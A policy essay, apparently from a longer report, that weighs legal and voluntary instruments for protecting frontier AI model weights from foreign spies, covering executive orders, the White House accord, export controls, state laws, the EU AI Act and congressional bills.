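Safeguards can reduce the harm to privacy while still allowing developers to search for spies. A developer can delete identity data once it no longer needs them, store them separately from conversations and let only a few investigators connect the two. A reporting law could forbid agencies to use the reports for unrelated matters such as immigration. It could also require developers to notify wrongly reported customers once secrecy is no longer necessary, and to publish how many accounts they reported and how many reports proved useful. The number of useful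 reports would show within a year or two whether AI reporting was repeating the banks' experience.

### Spies who switch to open-weight models

None of these measures affects a spy who runs an open-weight model on his own computers. Cato argues that evading AI checks this way, or by spreading work over several accounts, is cheaper and harder to notice than splitting bank deposits to stay below the reporting limit. If so, the checks would mainly burden honest people.

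The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. DeepSeek's technical report on V4, quoted in Lawfare, put the gap at about three to six months. The company was describing its own model, so the figure deserves some caution. IAPS estimated seven to eight months for China's AI ecosystem as a whole. The small British and American tests of hacking ability fit either estimate, with Kimi K3 scoring a little lower in July than Mythos Preview had in April.

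A lead of a few months can help defenders, who can use the stronger models to find and repair flaws in the meantime. IAPS also estimates that performance doubles every four months. At that rate, a model three months behind has about 60 per cent of the frontier's performance, and one eight months behind has a quarter. Running a large model also requires scarce chips. A Chinese technology blogger cited by Lawfare attributed V4's inability to process images to shortages of computing power and money. A spy using V4 would need another model to study satellite photographs. Rich intelligence services can pay for more hardware, but small contractors may not be able to.

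China-linked groups go to some trouble to pool accounts and survive bans, which suggests that spies still see an advantage in closed models. Low prices may be part of the attraction, since Google found that attackers also exploit free trials. Stricter checks would make access more expensive, even if they did not stop a determined intelligence service.

Delay helps much less with work that older models already do well. An open-weight model that is eight months behind can still translate a message into Arabic or compile dossiers on a congregation's members, and next year's open-weight models will do it better. Strict identity checks are therefore easiest to justify for the most advanced hacking abilities, where open-weight models are still behind. Requiring them for everyone who wants a translation would sacrifice far more privacy while barely hindering spies.

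## Legal instruments: from voluntary request to binding duty

A developer can have sound business reasons for refusing a security request that would benefit everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of measures costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a foreign service stealing a model's weights from 10 to 5 per cent. If the theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measures save it $100 million on average, so the company would lose $200 million by agreeing. If the theft would cost society $20 billion, the measures save society $1 billion on average, a net gain of $700 million.

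If the measures cost less than $100 million, the company should want them anyway, and a request with a good briefing may be enough. If they cost more than $1 billion, nobody should buy them. Between those figures, the government has to pay part of the cost or make refusal expensive. In the example, refusing would have to cost the company at least $200 million on average. Companies also care about their reputation and sometimes act on principle, so the real figure may be lower.

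The main instruments, as of early December 2026, differ a lot in how much they change this calculation:

| Instrument | Who must comply | Main duty | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | No developer | None; developers may offer early access to models | NSA and other agencies test the models | Nothing |
| White House accord | Six signatories, by promise | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | An auditor the company hires | Bad publicity |
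| Defence contract rules | Contractors with sensitive military information | Set security measures, incident reports | The contractor or an outside assessor | Lost contracts, fraud claims |
| Export controls | Anyone exporting controlled items | Obtain a licence first | Department of Commerce | Fines, prison |
| State laws | Developers of the largest models | Published safety plans, incident reports | State officials; also auditors in Illinois | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
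| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Risk management, cybersecurity, incident reports | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The executive order and its framework

Besides the voluntary 30-day early look, the order of 2 June lets a developer ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The Federal Register text expressly rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing or approval.

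Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and that President Trump rejected another that allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the 30-day period a "game changer" because developers could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the framework should cover only a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities. Thirty days may be enough to run standard tests, but it leaves little time to build the kind of software around a model that a patient intelligence service would.

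Officials finalised the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His statement is evidence that at least one developer is cooperating, but outsiders can't tell what the review found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

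The order would do little about theft even if every developer took part. Under it, the government must protect any model it receives, including from its own insiders, but developers are not asked to improve their own security. Officials can use a test to identify which models most deserve protection, but the weights of those models would remain just as easy to steal unless the developer chose to act on the result.

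### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and to stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways. Each company also promised an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

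The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own examiner. The accord itself has no penalty, but the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that advertised an audit it never carried out might face a claim.

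The accord now at least has deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the signatories agreed on 3 December that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. From February, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company who its auditor is and whether the committee has met, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

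For counterintelligence, the accord's omissions are a bigger problem than its lack of penalties. Its four promises, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, concern how models behave. None of them mentions stolen weights or employees who work for a foreign service, so a signatory could keep all four and still lose its best model to a spy. In the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in July 2023, leading developers did promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights.

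### Security rules in defence contracts

As a customer, the government can refuse to buy from a company with poor security. American defence contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. In November 2025 the Pentagon began to phase in a certification programme under which some contractors assess themselves and others need an outside assessor. A contractor that falsely claims to comply risks a fraud case. In May 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had failed to follow such rules on 29 contracts.

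These rules protect the military's information more than the supplier's. A developer that sells the Pentagon a chatbot may have to secure the systems that process Pentagon documents, while the servers where it trains its next model fall outside the rules. Congress tried to close this gap in the defence act for 2026, which directed the Pentagon to develop a framework for securing the AI it buys against threats including insiders, tampering and theft.

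Purchasing rules only influence companies that want the business. A developer would accept the $200 million net loss in the example to keep government work that it expects to yield $500 million in profit, but not to keep work that it expects to yield $50 million. The largest companies seem to value the work. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that technology giants were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

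A customer can also use this power for reasons unrelated to espionage. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company wanted to restrict what its models could be used for. The label stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued, according to Tom's Hardware. If a developer with good security can still lose its military business over a policy dispute, it has less reason to spend money on meeting the Pentagon's security rules.

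### The export-control order against Anthropic

The June action against Anthropic had much more force. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). About a day later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

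Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports". Under these rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. The rules fit fairly well when a foreign engineer reads a model's source code, but poorly when someone only types a question into a chat window, because the model stays on an American server. Rasser cites an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review* that makes this point, and he regards the law as unsettled.

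On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit, arguing that the order exceeded any legal power the department could have had. This was one of the few arguments available, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. In late July it was still unclear whether the department had been entitled to act, so other developers could not rule out receiving a similar letter.

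As a way to stop spies, the order was fast and hard to ignore, since a wilful breach of export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. But it treated a hospital in Germany and a Chinese intelligence contractor alike, and because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, Americans lost access too. It also did not require the company to fix the weakness Amazon had reported. An order to repair the safeguards within a week, or to switch off only the affected functions, would have been much less disruptive and better matched to the danger. Rasser's main complaint is that the government had no trusted process for checking the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy.

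Export controls on chips may make stolen model weights less useful, because a thief needs powerful hardware to run them at scale, but they leave the developer's own security unchanged. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Records released that week showed that the department had also approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had been shipped by then. Members of Congress were trying to add tighter limits to the annual defence bill.

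### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by outsiders or staff.

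The law makes a developer's promises binding but lets the developer decide what to promise. A company that aims to stop only amateurs can say so and comply. A more ambitious promise gives the attorney general another possible violation to pursue, so the law may encourage vague wording. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or half a per cent of the $200 million that the company in the example saves by refusing. The company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

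The reporting duty has a larger gap, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. Developers must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. But a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and secretly study it without hurting anyone at first, so the developer could discover even a very serious theft and have no duty under this provision to report it.

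The RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois also requires safety audits. Illinois could learn much more from an audit than California does from a published plan if the auditor examines how the company stores and guards its weights, but little more if the auditor only checks that the plan exists.

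### The EU AI Act

The EU's threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU.

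"Adequate" is vague, so a July 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches SL3 on RAND's scale. They must also include "other expected threat actors", which should cover foreign intelligence services for any leading model, although the developer makes the first judgement about whom to expect. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little.

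The code covers theft better than California's law does. A signatory that learns of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, must report it to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the act's duties some other way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it issued requests for information that month. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, but a company can be fined for ignoring a formal request under the act or answering it misleadingly. This can make a request a stronger tool than the letters that Representative Khanna sent to American developers.

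The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. If the company saw at least a one-in-three chance of that fine for refusing adequate security, the expected fine would cover the $200 million gap in the example. The chance is probably much lower at present, because the Commission has no record of enforcing these rules and its AI Office has no intelligence service to tell it which attackers a developer faces. National agencies could tell it, but they may be reluctant to give secrets to an EU body.

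### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the main federal bill for developers of the most capable models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a part of the broader Great American AI Act that became a separate proposal for audits and transparency reports. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

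The bill's effect on state law has become its most disputed part. The July text would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would allow stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This matters for security because a weak federal standard could otherwise prevent a state from, for example, requiring developers to report every theft of weights. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without him.

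Congress has not passed the American AI Security Act or the AI Cyber Defense Act either. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next, when Democrats will control both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers, but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Democrats won about 259 House seats, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes if every member votes, so any new duty would need Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

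### What makes security rules work

American industries have been subject to security rules for decades. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sets of such rules in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that successful rules need a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards that companies care about. When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

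From 2007 the federal government required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists and sent inspectors to check. In July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority expire. The plants were as dangerous as before, but CISA could no longer inspect them or make them follow their security plans. A law on AI security would need stable authority and funding, particularly since the threat-sharing law CISA 2015 has already lapsed twice.

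The health department's inspector general reported in November 2024 that federal audits of hospitals and insurers had examined only 8 of 180 requirements for protecting patients' data. None of the eight concerned physical or technical security, so a hospital could pass an audit even if it was weak in both.

Nuclear plants face a much tougher check. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock armed attack on each plant while federal inspectors watch, and the guards cannot pass on paperwork alone. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government team that tries to steal a harmless file from where a developer keeps its weights.

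RAND studied only seven sets of rules and could not observe how the same industries would have fared without them. Most of those rules were also not written to stop a leading intelligence service prepared to spend years on one target. The findings are therefore better evidence of how to get companies to comply than of whether compliance would keep Chinese or Russian spies out.

Mitch and colleagues propose three compliance systems for AI, along with self-regulation supported by government help, and judge them as follows:

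| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards in law, enforced by a government body | High | High | High |
| Authorisation needed for sales to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they also depend on the order in which a government does things. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which included audits and a rule that the government should buy only from developers that meet its conditions. The institute objected that the proposal lists steps that must happen in sequence, without stating what each one requires first. For instance, an auditor can't judge whether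 weights are secure enough until someone has decided which attackers they should be secure against.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

Voluntary measures can start almost at once. The White House accord came together within weeks of a series of worrying incidents and gave its signatories about three months to hire auditors. Congress, by contrast, had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. Officials can also change a voluntary request as soon as attackers change their methods, whereas developers may spend years meeting a statutory requirement that is no longer useful.

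Companies may also be more candid with an agency that cannot punish them. If reporting a break-in can lead to a fine or a shutdown, a developer's lawyers will want to investigate before the company reports it, which gives the intruders more time.

These are good arguments for sharing information, which costs little and often benefits the company that does it, but they are weaker for expensive protection. In the example, the company fully understands the danger and still declines because most of the loss would fall on others, which a friendlier relationship with the government does not change.

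Competition makes voluntary action harder still, because a careful developer may lose business to a careless one. An agreement among developers to be equally careful raises the same antitrust doubts as sharing data on distillation. Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

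### Binding standards and the objections to them

A binding standard addresses this problem because it applies to every major developer. Suppose that $220 million of the $300 million cost in the example comes from losing business to less careful rivals. If those rivals had to take the same measures, that part of the cost would mostly disappear. The remaining cost of about $80 million is less than the $100 million the company would save, so the company would be better off under the rule. Developers may therefore support a standard that none of them would adopt alone. Foreign competitors complicate this, since an American law would not slow down a developer that operates only in China.

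Critics worry that a law would be out of date before it took effect, which is a real danger if legislators write technical details into the statute. They could instead specify the kind of attacker that a developer must be able to stop, and let a regulator update the list of measures. Mitch and colleagues suggest a similar mix of fixed requirements and required outcomes. The regulator would still need engineers who understand frontier models, and would have to compete with developers' salaries to hire them.

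Box-ticking is a more serious objection, since the health-care audits show that it happens. A developer could buy an approved product, file the right form and still be easy to steal from. The best answer is to test security by attacking it, as the nuclear inspectors do, and to give the result more weight than the paperwork. Mitch and colleagues include independent government penetration tests in the strictest of their systems. Such tests also don't easily go out of date, because the attacking team can use whatever methods foreign spies are using that year.

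Rules often burden small companies more, because they have fewer lawyers and less revenue to cover the cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association made this argument against differing state rules at a debate on 1 December. The argument applies better to broad AI laws than to frontier rules, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations is not small. Still, spending $300 million on security would ruin a developer with revenue just above California's $500 million threshold. A standard should therefore depend on how valuable the weights would be to a spy, and developers whose models are well behind the frontier should face fewer requirements.

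Voluntary arrangements can harm small companies too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers were among those who saw the secret framework under the June order, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. With a published law, a start-up can at least read the same text as Google.

The risk that officials will abuse their power is the hardest objection to answer. Even the voluntary June order worried Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, whom Tom's Hardware quotes as warning that letting the government help decide who gets early access could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic, for example, received both the supply-chain label and the export-control letter within about three months of falling out with the Pentagon. That sequence does not prove retaliation,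 and Rasser deliberately avoids relying on the theory, but a company cannot easily trust a regulator that leaves the question open.

Rasser replies that officials already have this power and use it with few rules. He wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews, with emergency powers designed for the purpose and protections against capture by industry or politicians. His argument is partly persuasive, because a law can require the agency to state its evidence, choose the mildest remedy that works and allow a quick appeal. But unless Congress also limits the older powers, an administration that finds the new process inconvenient could bypass it by sending another export-control letter.

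### Direct protection by the government

Even under a legal duty, a company could not deal alone with the kind of attacker that RAND's SL5 is meant to stop, because no private security team has the necessary intelligence or legal powers. Countries expect a port to lock its gates, but not to defend itself against a foreign navy. If frontier models become as strategically important as their developers and many officials believe they will, the same reasoning supports government help with guarded sites, staff vetting and test attacks.

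The government could also pay for part of the protection. In the example, the measures save people outside the company $900 million on average. A subsidy of slightly more than $200 million would persuade the company to adopt them, so the public would get back more than four times what it spent. With a subsidy, the government also wouldn't need to find and punish companies that refuse, although someone would still have to check that the developer spent the money on security rather than on more chips.

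The weakness in this calculation is that developers who know the government will pay have reason to exaggerate their costs and delay measures they would otherwise have bought themselves. Taxpayers may also resent subsidising some of the world's most valuable companies. The government could reduce both problems by helping only with protection against intelligence services and requiring developers to pay for protection against lesser threats. It could also charge fees for the use of secure facilities.

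Under direct protection, an agency can send a test team long before it can finish a data centre. Direct protection also brings officials closer to a developer's secrets than any other instrument. A government that guards the servers and vets the staff could easily influence which research goes ahead or which customers get access. Written limits, an independent inspector and a developer's right to leave would help guard against this. But the right to leave becomes less useful over time, because a company that has moved its best models into a government facility may have nowhere else safe enough to keep them.
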